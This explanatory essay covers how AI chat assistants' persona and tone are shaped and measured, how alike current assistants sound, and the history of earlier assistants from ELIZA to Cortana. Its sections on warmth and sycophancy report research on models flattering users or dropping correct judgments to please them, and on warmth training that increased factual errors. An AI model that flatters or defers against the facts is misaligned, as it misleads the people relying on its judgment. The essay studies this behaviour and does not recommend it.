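# Persona and tone in mainstream AI chat assistants

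## What an assistant's persona and tone are, and where they are set

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat assistants made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google respectively. A person types a request in ordinary language, and a large language model produces the reply. The model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict how a passage continues. The three companies compete and train their models in different ways, but at their default settings the assistants have much the same manner: orderly, courteous, helpful and hard to offend.

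An assistant's persona is the consistent character it presents, including its manner, the values it appears to hold and what it says it is. Tone is narrower and refers to how a reply is worded (warm or cool, formal or casual, hedged or blunt), as distinct from its content, which is the facts, advice or judgment it conveys. The default style is the persona and tone a user gets without changing any settings or giving any instructions about style.

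### One request in several styles

Tone is easiest to see when the request stays the same. On a help page for ChatGPT, OpenAI prints answers to the question "How should I spend a rainy day indoors?" in each of the product's personality presets, which are ready-made styles that a user can choose in the settings. Here are four of them, in excerpt:

| Preset | Words from the reply | Manner |
|---|---|---|
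| Default | "the perfect excuse to slow down" | Reassures, then offers ideas by mood |
| Cynical | "hide from humanity without feeling antisocial" | Jokes about the projects people keep postponing |
| Efficient | "Read, cook, clean, repair, or work on indoor hobbies." | Bare list with no greeting |
| Friendly | "make something warm to drink, wear the heavy socks" | Chats, and sorts ideas into comfort or getting unstuck |

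The Efficient and Friendly replies both suggest reading and organizing something, files in one and a closet in the other. But the Efficient reply lists actions in two sentences, while the Friendly one begins with what the user might want from the day.

Tone and content are not completely separate, though, because friendly words leave less room for information in an answer of fixed length. ChatGPT also has a warmth setting, and *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, another OpenAI help page, describes the "less" option as more neutral in emotion but equal in length and completeness. The page's two sample answers about preparing for a job interview are both 26 words long, but the warm one uses ten of those words for encouragement and leaves out the other's advice to research the company and confirm the logistics.

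On these pages, OpenAI uses "personality" to mean something close to tone. It says a preset changes neither what ChatGPT can do nor the safety rules it follows, and that someone who asks for Python code or a résumé gets a result suited to that task whatever the preset. A persona also includes the attitude the assistant shows towards the person asking. In *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture on how developers shape a model's personality, Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that researchers had trained towards several characters. When asked where to buy steroids, every version declines to help. The original does so in five words, the sarcastic version suggests that the user hopes to be the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the caring one gently recommends healthier approaches.

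Researchers can also measure a persona in a model's internal activity. Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the internal activity of three open models in their default character and compared it with the activity when the same models played other roles. In all three, the default activity was close to that of the "generalist" role, and in Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma it was far from that of the "fool", "zealot" and "narcissist" roles. The defaults still differed between models, with Gemma's coming out as calm and methodical and Llama's as patient and diplomatic.

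### Why a neutral reply still has a style

OpenAI describes ChatGPT's Default preset as clear and neutral, but one of its own samples of that preset, a reply to a request for a text adventure game, opens by promising a "space romp", adds a rocket emoji and closes with an offer to build more features. A reply without those touches would still have a style. In another OpenAI sample, an anxious user wonders about an hour's silence after a message was read, and the Efficient preset's reply begins, "You are assuming intent from silence." That sentence has no joke, greeting or sympathy, and many people would hear it as a rebuke.

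Replies vary in length, in how much they hedge, and in whether they use headings, apologise when correcting an error, or end by offering more help. Leaving out headings or an apology is as much a choice as including them, and the companies treat it that way. OpenAI's control for headers and lists sits beside its controls for warmth and emoji. In OpenAI's developer guide, *Shaping your agent's personality*, the sample instructions for an efficient agent forbid greetings, emojis and closing remarks.

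Formatting also affects tone. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's instructions to Claude. In the newer version, Anthropic tells Claude not to use formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats, on the grounds that any formatting makes a conversation feel more formal. Both versions prohibit bullet points when Claude declines a task, because prose makes the refusal gentler.

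### Warmth, politeness and sycophancy

Warmth is wording that conveys friendliness, care or empathy. Politeness is observing ordinary courtesies, which an assistant can do without warmth. Sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation that the facts or the situation do not warrant.

Suppose someone asks an assistant to review a plan for a twelve-seat café that assumes 300 customers a day. A polite reply might be, "Please check the daily figure, as 300 looks too high for twelve seats." A warm reply might be, "You've obviously put your heart into this. Twelve seats won't bring in 300 people a day, so let's fix that number first." A sycophantic reply might be, "What a fantastic plan! 300 a day is very achievable." The polite and warm replies both point out the mistake, which would save the owner money. A plain reply such as "The figures are sound" would be just as sycophantic as the gushing one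 if the model had changed its assessment to please the owner.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-by-two table to distinguish engaging with a user's view from deferring to it. In its example, a user likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be bad. The reply can engage with the user's view or dismiss it and, separately, can keep the model's own verdict or give it up. A reply that acknowledges the poem's appeal and then points out its flaws engages without deferring. A flat "I like the poem" gives up the model's verdict without addressing the user's view.

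The difference is hard to measure. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) points out that validation, paraphrase and emotional attunement can each be good communication in one context and sycophancy in another, so the form of a reply is not enough to tell which it is. Isley and colleagues took comments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, kept those that answered yes, and had a model rewrite them to sound more receptive. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases, but they scored much higher than the originals on common measures of "social sycophancy", which count things like validation and positive wording.

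*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by first checking whether the user's claim should be corrected. Its automated grader places each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags a reply only when it fails to challenge a claim that should be challenged. The grader's labels matched those of the majority of human labellers on 275 of 299 test items. This approach seems better because a score that rises whenever a reply is kind cannot show whether the kindness misleads anyone.

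### The layers at which style is set

The default style builds up in layers, and different people control each one.

The bottom layer is the base model, which has learned only to continue text and has not yet been trained as an assistant. Its habits come from the text it learned from, so the company shapes them mainly by choosing that text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared model output with human writing and found that, in English, a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts overall. But some habits that people associate with assistants are already present in base models. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared essays by the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same ten topics. The base version used markdown (the simple code for headings, bold type and lists) 28 times, and the assistant version used it five times. The comparison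 covered one small model and a few thousand words from each version, but it shows that later training can weaken an inherited habit as well as strengthen it.

All training after the base model is called post-training. It usually begins with fine-tuning on example replies, which teaches the model the manner of the examples as well as their content. Whoever writes or selects the examples therefore controls the manner. This is usually the company's staff and contractors, though outsiders can also fine-tune any model whose weights are public. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, isolated the effect of manner. They collected 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, rewrote each reply to be warmer while keeping its content, and trained five models on the result. To measure warmth, they compared how likely a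 text would be after the words "The friend said" with how likely it would be after "The stranger said". Most of the gain in warmth came within two passes through the data. The models also made more errors on factual and medical questions, although the rewriting was meant to preserve the facts.

Preference training makes a model produce more of the replies that people, or models standing in for them, rate higher. Typically a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and its scores guide the training. A rater who picks one of two replies judges manner and substance together, so training rewards both. The company decides who rates the replies and under what instructions, but the raters' own taste also affects the ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of such ratings and found a modest preference for the more agreeable reply where crowdworkers had picked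 the more helpful of two. That preference almost vanished in a set that drew on annotators in five countries and aimed to capture diverse values.

Character training is post-training that targets personality traits chosen by the developer's staff, rather than skills or safety rules. Anthropic introduced it with Claude 3, and Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character there, has described the procedure. She writes out the traits, then the model generates questions that users might ask, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the traits. The procedure uses no human ratings. Lambert's textbook chapter *Crafting Model Character and Products* presents much of the work as control over the exact language in the training data, down to removing stock words such as "Certainly". Character training makes personas more stable. When researchers told models to break out of character,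 those with prompted personas did so easily, while those with trained personas kept showing their traits. The chapter also notes that companies had published little of this work by mid-2026.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company or developer places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It takes effect at once and needs no retraining. In its system prompt for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic asks for a warm tone, brief caveats, no more than one question per reply and no swearing unless the user swears or asks for it. It also bans the words "genuinely" and "honestly". Breunig, who found the same ban in the prompt for Fable 5.1, interprets it as a quick fix for a habit that was hard to train out or was reported too late. Anthropic publishes these prompts for its consumer apps, but not in full. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't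 want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that rules for ending an abusive conversation still applied after they no longer appeared in the published text. Developers at other firms that build products on the same model write their own instructions.

The user's settings and memory come last. Besides choosing a preset, users have been able to adjust ChatGPT's warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use since December 2025 (Engadget, 2025). They can also write custom instructions, which OpenAI's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025) recommends for tone, level of detail and focus. Users influence tone less deliberately through memory. ChatGPT keeps facts and preferences from earlier chats and supplies them to the model in later ones, and OpenAI warns that a remembered preference for serious replies may override the user's chosen preset. Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans, and users can edit or delete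 its contents, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

The user controls the top layer, at least formally, but its effects are hard to predict. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's account of its written standard for model behaviour, describes defaults as a "best guess" for cases where nobody has stated a preference. Tone may change in response to hints in a conversation, but truthfulness and objectivity should give way only to an explicit instruction. Models do not reliably follow this distinction. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points across 14 models, even though a profile is not a request for agreement.

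Users who never open the settings get the persona and tone the company has most recently chosen. For example, Mirchandani (2026) reported in *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to* that in June 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, more conversational.

Each company can shape its assistant's voice in half a dozen places, and they do not all use them in the same way. Anthropic has shaped Claude's character by having the model rank its own answers against written traits, while OpenAI, according to Lambert, tuned at least one ChatGPT update on users' thumbs-up ratings. Yet their stated aims are similar. Anthropic wants a model that is warm but still willing to push back, and OpenAI wants one that is direct, and as warm and professional as the context calls for. Why do companies with different methods arrive at such a similar default, and is that a good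 thing?

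## How alike mainstream assistants sound

Assistants can show the same character traits, take the same attitude to a user's problem, come up with the same ideas or use the same phrases. Researchers have measured all four kinds of resemblance, and some are much stronger than others.

### Preferred traits

Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, compared the characters of nine models from nine developers, among them GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They avoided personality questionnaires, which psychologists designed to tell people apart and which give unreliable results with language models. Instead they made each model choose between traits:

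1. A system prompt names two traits, for example "poetic" and "methodical". It tells the model to adopt one of them and not to reveal which.
2. The model replies to a user's message.
3. Another model, the judge, reads the reply and decides which trait it shows.
4. That trait gains points and the other loses them, under the Elo system that chess federations use to rank players.

The researchers ran this 10,256 times for each model, drawing pairs at random from a list of 144 traits. The number of trials is close to the number of possible pairs. The results rank all 144 traits for each model, from those it adopts most readily to those it avoids.

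The nine rankings were similar. Their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.763 across the 36 pairs of models. It was lowest for Qwen3 and Trinity-Mini, at 0.636. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which come from competing companies, had a correlation of 0.906.

Traits such as systematic, methodical and analytical ranked highest. "Structured" ranked first for six of the nine models and no lower than ninth for any of them. "Foolish" and "sycophantic" were in the bottom 15 for every model. Rankings varied most between models for traits in the middle of the list, such as poetic, contemplative and playful. The standard deviation of a trait's rank across models averaged 9.2 places near the top of the list, 15.7 near the bottom and 22.5 in the middle.

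That pattern is partly arithmetic. A trait can average a rank near 1 only if almost every model ranks it there, whereas a middling average can come from either agreement or disagreement. But nine random rankings would give a spread of about 40 places, so the models agree somewhat even on traits in the middle. One exception is "poetic", whose spread of 36.8 places was close to what chance would produce.

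Krishna and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, the OpenAI model whose removal from ChatGPT in August 2025 upset many users. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, "poetic" fell from 29th place to 124th, the largest drop of any trait. "Enthusiastic" fell 47 places, while "patient" rose from 79th to 17th and "structured" from ninth to first. By this measure, GPT-5.1 is more like Claude Haiku 4.5, a competitor's model, than like GPT-4o: its trait ranking correlates at 0.906 with Haiku's and 0.831 with GPT-4o's. The two OpenAI models probably share a base model, in which case the change came from later training.

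All these figures depend on one judge. If it tends to label any tidy answer "structured", it will make all nine models look more alike than they are. Krishna and colleagues tried to limit this by using a base model, GLM-4.5 Air, as the judge, but they acknowledge that it may still be biased. Each test conversation was only one reply long, and for most developers they tested a smaller, cheaper model and assumed that the larger ones behave similarly. A bigger problem is that the task told models to pick one trait over another, and a model that picks "methodical" over "poetic" may not sound methodical to a user who has given no such instruction.

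### The default attitude to a user's problem

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) tested assistants in conditions closer to ordinary use, with human replies for comparison. They took 1,280 situations that people had described on 14 kinds of Reddit advice forum, along with replies that forum members had selected. They then gave the situations to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro without saying which forum each came from.

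A judge model scored each reply on how soothing or challenging it was, and on whether it helped the person see the situation realistically and make their own decision. Each reply falls into one of five stances based on these scores. A "Healer" comforts and a "Stoic" challenges, both constructively. An "Enabler" comforts without helping the person think, a "Doomer" is harsh and offers no way forward, and a "Technician" gives neutral practical help.

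Healer replies made up between 91.3% and 99.8% of each model's replies, compared with 46.2% of the human ones. Kumar and colleagues also calculated how many stances each source effectively used, on a scale from 1 (always the same stance) to 5 (all used equally). The human replies scored 3.87, and the models scored between 1.01 and 1.45. Using other judge models changed the size of the gap but not its direction.

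The human replies came from many writers, and one person answering all 1,280 posts would probably vary less than the group did. The comparison may therefore exaggerate how inflexible a model is next to a single human adviser. Even so, three companies' models took the same reassuring stance more than nine times in ten, and here nobody had told them to choose a trait.

### The same ideas

The assistants also tend to give similar answers to requests that have no single right one. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, collecting 50 answers from each model to every request. It compared the answers using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. Replies from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while replies paired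 at random scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some replies shared exact wording, as when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in describing a range of iPhone cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models compared it to a river.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that random pairs are too easy a comparison. Two replies to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected pairs of replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas, 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8 for similarity, a threshold that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but it is unclear how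 much because nobody had collected human answers to the same requests.

When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the replies still mentioned a river. However, time drew some of the least varied replies of the 12 topics they tested, so this result makes the models look more alike than they usually are.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) counts single-word answers instead of using embeddings or judge models. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", asked for one word, and repeated each prompt eight times. The models included recent ones such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. About 95% of the trees named were oaks and 95% of the tools were hammers. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

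Models do not choose these words for being common, since "serendipity" is one of the rarest of the 122 words that the models gave in reply to that prompt. The one-word limit does not explain the result either, because oak was just as dominant when Parikh dropped that limit. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with records of what people say.

The major companies' main assistants were the most conformist models in the census, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the most predictable answers. Models with little post-training, or trained towards an unusual persona, were the least conformist. Parikh found no general trend over time after controlling for model size, although successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist and Claude's fifth generation became less so.

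A model's choice of tree isn't evidence about its warmth or politeness, but models also resemble one another in longer writing. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares essays by people and by models on questions from *New York Times* debates. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Even when asked for diverse answers, a typical model produced only about half of the main arguments people had made.

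### Shared habits of wording

When models edit someone else's writing, they change its style in similar ways. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three models from different providers rewrote 300 personal stories. Given only a general request to improve the text, all three used fewer contractions, less first person, more varied vocabulary and more elaborate punctuation. None of the 13 measured features rose in one model's rewrites and fell in another's.

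*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) compared human writing with conversations, coding sessions and essays by nine recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and two Chinese developers. All nine more often used lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." They also used more word pairs that never occur in the human texts. The human texts for chat were film and television subtitles, a poor match for a conversation with an assistant, but the same habits appeared when the models' essays were compared with students' essays on the same assignments.

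These habits can change quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of features that make text hard to read.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, offer a way to classify such habits. They define a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that has little to do with what the conversation needs at that point. Repetition alone does not qualify, since a technical term may need repeating and a distressed person may need reassurance. For each of their seven categories, they therefore pose a question about context:

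| Category | What it looks like | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical preference | Favourite words, such as "delve" | Does the word draw a distinction the sentence needs? |
| Stock framing | The same openings, summaries and offers to continue | Does it help the reader, or appear whatever the task? |
| Rhetorical template | Formulaic contrasts and inflated significance | Does it advance the argument? |
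| Praise and validation | Routine approval of a question or plan | Has the model assessed the claim it praises? |
| Canned empathy | The same reassurance for different troubles | Does it respond to this person's situation? |
| Local repetition | Repeated clauses or explanations | Does the repetition teach or summarize anything? |
| Excessive elaboration | Preambles, headings, caveats and restatements | Is the information worth the reading time? |

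Wu and colleagues then looked for evidence on the current models of eight developers, as of 1 October 2026. They found few comparable measurements of the newest releases and relied largely on users' accounts, which made up 28 of their 64 sources. People complained of dense wording in GPT-6 Astra, long preambles in Grok 4.7 and strange coinages in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while several found Claude Opus 5.5 clearer than its predecessor. Such accounts are useful for deciding what to test. But they come from people who chose to post, often without the prompt or the full reply, so they cannot show how common a habit is or whether one company's assistant has it more than another's.

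### What still tells them apart

Despite this similarity, a classifier can usually tell which company's model wrote a text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained one on chat replies from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The first token of a reply (a word or part of one) was enough for about 50% accuracy. Shuffling the words barely reduced its accuracy, so much of the difference lies in which words a model uses. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the replies, so the differences go beyond favourite words.

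Those models date from 2024, but newer ones remain just as distinct. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models to name the developer of the model that wrote each text, without a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right developer for about 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

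The models also largely agreed on which traits identified each company's writing. They described GPT as hedging its claims, pointing out gaps in the evidence and favouring aphorisms; Claude as treating opposing views charitably, having a dry wit and ending quietly; and Gemini as piling up adjectives and clichés. They also cited small clues, such as the spaces Claude puts around dashes. These are the models' own explanations, which may not reflect how they reached their verdicts. None of the texts was a chat reply.

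Two models can be easy to tell apart and still be similar overall. A classifier needs only one reliable clue, whereas the correlations that Krishna and colleagues report cover 144 traits. Models remain identifiable even when they imitate someone else. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), researchers had six models write reviews in the styles of particular people, and the results still clustered by model.

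Some of the likeness may come from copying. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, the three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, to Claude. They attributed most texts by Grok 4.7 and Qwen3.8 Max to GPT. Desai and colleagues note that this fits reports of distillation, or training one model on another's output. Elon Musk has testified that his company xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. If distillation explains the likeness, the makers of these models did not all arrive at the same style independently, and counting each model as a separate case would overstate how widely developers have converged.

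The assistants also differ in how they handle requests that set two values against each other. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 such requests for *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. Claude models tended to favor ethical responsibility, Gemini to favor emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok to favor efficiency. The researchers wrote the requests to provoke disagreement, so the models will diverge less often in everyday use. Still, two assistants with the same courteous manner may write quite different paragraphs for the board.

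The assistants mostly share a general manner and their first ideas. They are orderly, reassure people who bring them a problem, avoid seeming foolish, and choose the most typical example. They differ in how playful or poetic they are, in details of phrasing and punctuation, and in which value they put first when two conflict. A good explanation of the shared style has to allow for these differences and for change over time, since GPT-4o was much more poetic than the model that followed it.

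## Earlier assistants and their personalities, from ELIZA to Bing Chat

Designers were adjusting the tone of conversational software long before large language models existed. In most of the older products, people wrote each reply by hand or wrote the rules that produced it, so they had to decide how the program would address a user who was lost, bored or abusive. Several of them have since explained their decisions, including some they regret.

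### ELIZA

ELIZA, the first widely known conversational program, had the manner of a psychotherapist. Joseph Weizenbaum built it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and explained how it worked in *ELIZA* (1966). The program searched the user's sentence for keywords and chose the highest-ranked one. A rule attached to that keyword split the sentence into parts and inserted some of them into a stock reply. For example, a rule could turn "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you" by dropping the opening and swapping the pronouns. When the sentence contained no keyword, the program printed a content-free remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

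ELIZA's rules were in a script separate from the program, so it could have had a different character. But the only serious scripts in 1966 imitated Rogerian psychotherapists, who encourage clients to talk by reflecting their words back to them. Weizenbaum chose this role because a psychiatric interview is one of the few conversations in which one party can "assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says, "Tell me about boats," the patient supposes that the request has a purpose. Weizenbaum gave the same reason in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967).

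Weizenbaum thought users credited ELIZA with knowledge and insight, which preserved their sense of being heard. In the sample conversation he printed, the user remarks that ELIZA is not very aggressive and does not argue. It could hardly have argued, since it had no information about the subject being discussed.

In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to ELIZA. She had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was. This is the most famous episode in ELIZA's history, and it does not fit the common retelling of that history as a story about a machine that fooled its users.

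### Microsoft Bob

Microsoft gave software a personality because computers intimidated many of the people it wanted as customers. Karen Fries, who managed the project that became Microsoft Bob, told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that people who could not get a computer to write a letter blamed themselves. She found it horrible that a product could hurt someone's self-esteem.

Trower (2010), who reviewed Microsoft Bob at Bill Gates's request, recalls Fries's argument for it in *Bob and Beyond*. Fries compared choosing among a program's commands to facing a supermarket's cereal aisle. A good restaurant with a vast menu has waiters to help people choose, and she proposed that software should too. Beginners seemed to agree. Technologizer's *The Bob Chronicles* (2010) reports that focus groups saw an animated duck acting as an on-screen helper, and that one man grabbed Fries's arm and begged for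 a duck that would "always be there and tell me what to do".

Microsoft also drew on research by Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University, who had found that people apply social rules to computers. Reeves told Stanford News that computers would have to follow such rules, including politeness, to be accepted. Microsoft tested Bob's 14 animated guides against about 200 of these rules.

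Microsoft Bob, released in early 1995, replaced the usual desktop with a cartoon living room, where users clicked on a checkbook to pay bills or a calendar to make appointments. Each guide had its own way of talking. In an example from Winograd's *Profile 7. Microsoft Bob*, a rabbit called Hopper gently suggests saving a file before closing the program, while Ruby, a parrot, squawks, "Hey! You forgot to save that." ChatGPT's personality presets similarly change the wording of a message to suit the character the user has picked.

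The product failed quickly. Trower writes that many users found it childish and condescending, and that even people who found it useful would not have wanted to admit it. The guide also disappeared whenever someone needed a function that only Windows offered, and some users could not find their way back to Bob. One reader of Trower's article remembered that the guide would offer to change the password after three wrong attempts, so its friendliness made the password useless.

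Some users liked Bob, and Trower told Gates and Fries at the time that the idea was sound but badly executed. A comment under the article, signed by Fries, calls the account "entirely accurate". Bob's users objected to condescension and to a helper that vanished when the task became difficult. This evidence does not show that people hate cartoon helpers, though Bob later gained a reputation as proof that they do.

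### Clippy and the research it left out

Microsoft's Office team kept the character but dropped the house interface. Steven Sinofsky, a manager who worked on Office 97, writes in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown* that the team had noticed most offices had a "guru", the colleague everyone asked for help with the software. The team set out to build one into the product. It was meant to understand questions in ordinary language, notice when someone was struggling and have a calming personality.

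Gates was sceptical of the character. He called it a clown and acted out skits of himself clicking "next" over and over until he wanted it out of the way. The team tested the idea more heavily than any earlier Office feature, with trials in shopping malls and repeat studies in Japan and Europe. By Sinofsky's account, participants were usually surprised and often pleased. The default character was a paper clip named Clippit, better known as Clippy, which users could swap for a dog, a cat or a plain Office logo.

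Meanwhile, a group at Microsoft Research had been studying when a program should offer help. In *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz describes how the group began in 1993 by watching people use software. Experts in that software tried to infer users' problems from their behaviour, and the researchers built the cues these experts relied on into Bayesian models, which turn evidence into probabilities and revise them as more evidence arrives. As someone worked, the Lumière prototype estimated what they might need help with and, separately, whether they would mind an interruption.

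The separate estimate matters because whether an interruption is worthwhile depends on how likely the user is to want help. Let *p* be that probability, *b* the benefit of a welcome offer and *h* the harm of an unwelcome one. An interruption is worthwhile only if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*, which means that *p* must exceed *h* / (*b* + *h*). If an unwelcome offer does three times as much harm as a welcome one does good, the program should offer help only if the user is more than 75% likely to want it.

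Lumière let users set the threshold with a slider that ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more". When the estimate passed the threshold, a small window appeared without taking control away from the user's document. If the user ignored the window, it closed with the words "Sorry for the Bother" in its title.

Office 97 included only part of this work. The Bayesian models interpreted questions and context when a user asked for help, but simpler, fixed rules determined when the character offered an unrequested tip. Horvitz writes that the researchers heard of this plan and worried that it would distract people.

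The most notorious rule applied when someone opened a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return. Clippy then displayed a message that the user seemed to be writing a letter and offered help. The guess was almost certainly right, but most people who start a letter know how to write one and do not want help. Sinofsky calls this rule "really the mistake", and adds that accepting the offer opened a very complicated series of options that few people used.

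Horvitz and Sinofsky disagree about whether using more of the research would have saved Clippy. Horvitz hoped that later versions would use Lumière's method for deciding when to interrupt. Sinofsky writes that the Bayesian approach "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands. He also writes that it hurt when the researcher later told *The Economist* that Microsoft had not used enough of the technology. Office 97's users never experienced Lumière's method for deciding when to interrupt, so their dislike of Clippy doesn't show whether that method would have helped.

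They complained about much more than letters. Trower describes a character that blocked the application until a new user acknowledged it, appeared uninvited, and danced when someone saved a file. Another assistant, an Einstein figure called Genius, sneezed when told to leave. Luke Swartz, a Stanford student, interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different characters to find out whether the concept or its execution was at fault. He blamed both, according to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, and concluded that a helper should let people feel in control and follow human etiquette. Some of his interviewees, however, found Clippy helpful and even entertaining.

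Contrary to popular belief, users could turn Clippy off. Sinofsky says the team added that setting after hostile reactions from technical users, and Swartz had turned his own assistant off. Microsoft also kept Clippy in Office after 2001, the year it is popularly believed to have removed it. Office XP, launched that May, still contained the assistant, switched off by default, as Computerwoche's *Microsoft turns 35* notes, and Horvitz lists it as part of Office 2003 too. Newcomb (2019), in *Microsoft Revived and Killed Clippy*, shows Gates and Jeff Bezos bidding it farewell at the Office XP launch, but this was publicity.

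Sinofsky also rejects the more favorable view that Clippy was ahead of its time. He thinks the idea was reasonable but that younger people didn't need it, because they had grown up with computers and weren't afraid of losing hours of work by pressing the wrong key.

### SmarterChild

In 2001, a startup called ActiveBuddy launched SmarterChild, a chatbot on instant-messaging services that looked up things like weather, sports scores and stock prices. It never interrupted users, who had to add it to their contacts and write to it first.

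According to Hsu's *SmarterChild* (2025), people wrote all of the chatbot's replies. The engineers made a simple scripting language so that a content team without technical training could write them. The team included schoolteachers, book publishers and a rock musician. The software matched patterns in a message to find out what the user wanted. When a word was ambiguous, it asked, for example, whether "Java" meant the coffee, the island or the programming language.

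The company soon found that 97% of SmarterChild's users, many of them teenagers, were chatting for fun, which it classified as "inane chat". The bot's personality grew to suit them. Over one weekend the musician compiled a database of swearwords and wrote comebacks such as "are all humans so rude?", and SmarterChild became known for its snark. At its peak it had more than 17 million users.

This made SmarterChild popular but not profitable. ActiveBuddy tried using bots to promote films and albums and to provide customer support for companies such as Comcast. InternetNews' *ActiveBuddy Retires SmarterChild on AIM* reported that the company at one point withdrew SmarterChild from AOL's messenger, partly because its popularity had become troublesome. Microsoft bought ActiveBuddy in 2006 and shelved the technology. Peter Levitan, one of the founders, thought SmarterChild's personality was the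 part worth missing. Motherboard's *A History of SmarterChild* compares its answer to "Do you sleep?" with Siri's. Siri replied that it didn't need much sleep but that it was nice of the user to ask, while SmarterChild said that it dreamed of "a world where man and machine can coexist in peace and happiness".

### The voice assistants

Siri came from a startup spun out of SRI International, a research institute in California, and Apple launched its version with the iPhone 4S in October 2011. Shawn Carolan, one of the startup's investors, later said SmarterChild had proved there was demand for such products. Bianca Bosker's 2013 history of Siri in the *Huffington Post* says its makers had planned a character that was otherworldly, vaguely aware of popular culture and dry in its humour. Early users posted its jokes online, including the list of swamps, reservoirs and metal foundries it offered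 to anyone who asked where to hide a body.

Writers could prepare jokes only for questions they expected, and some questions were riskier than others. In 2019 the *Guardian* published extracts from internal Apple guidelines under which staff had to keep Siri "guarded" on controversial subjects. Siri could decline to engage, deflect the question or give neutral information. When asked about feminism, it was supposed to support equality without taking a position on the word "feminism".

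Microsoft released Cortana in 2014 and named it after a character in the *Halo* video games. As part of the design work, Microsoft interviewed human personal assistants. These assistants kept notes about their employers' preferences, so Microsoft gave Cortana a Notebook where users could see and edit what it had stored about them. A team of professional writers, including a playwright and a novelist, wrote its replies. Deborah Harrison, one of the writers, said in 2016 that many early questions were about Cortana's sex life. The team did not want the character to seem subservient, so it wrote irritated replies to abuse.

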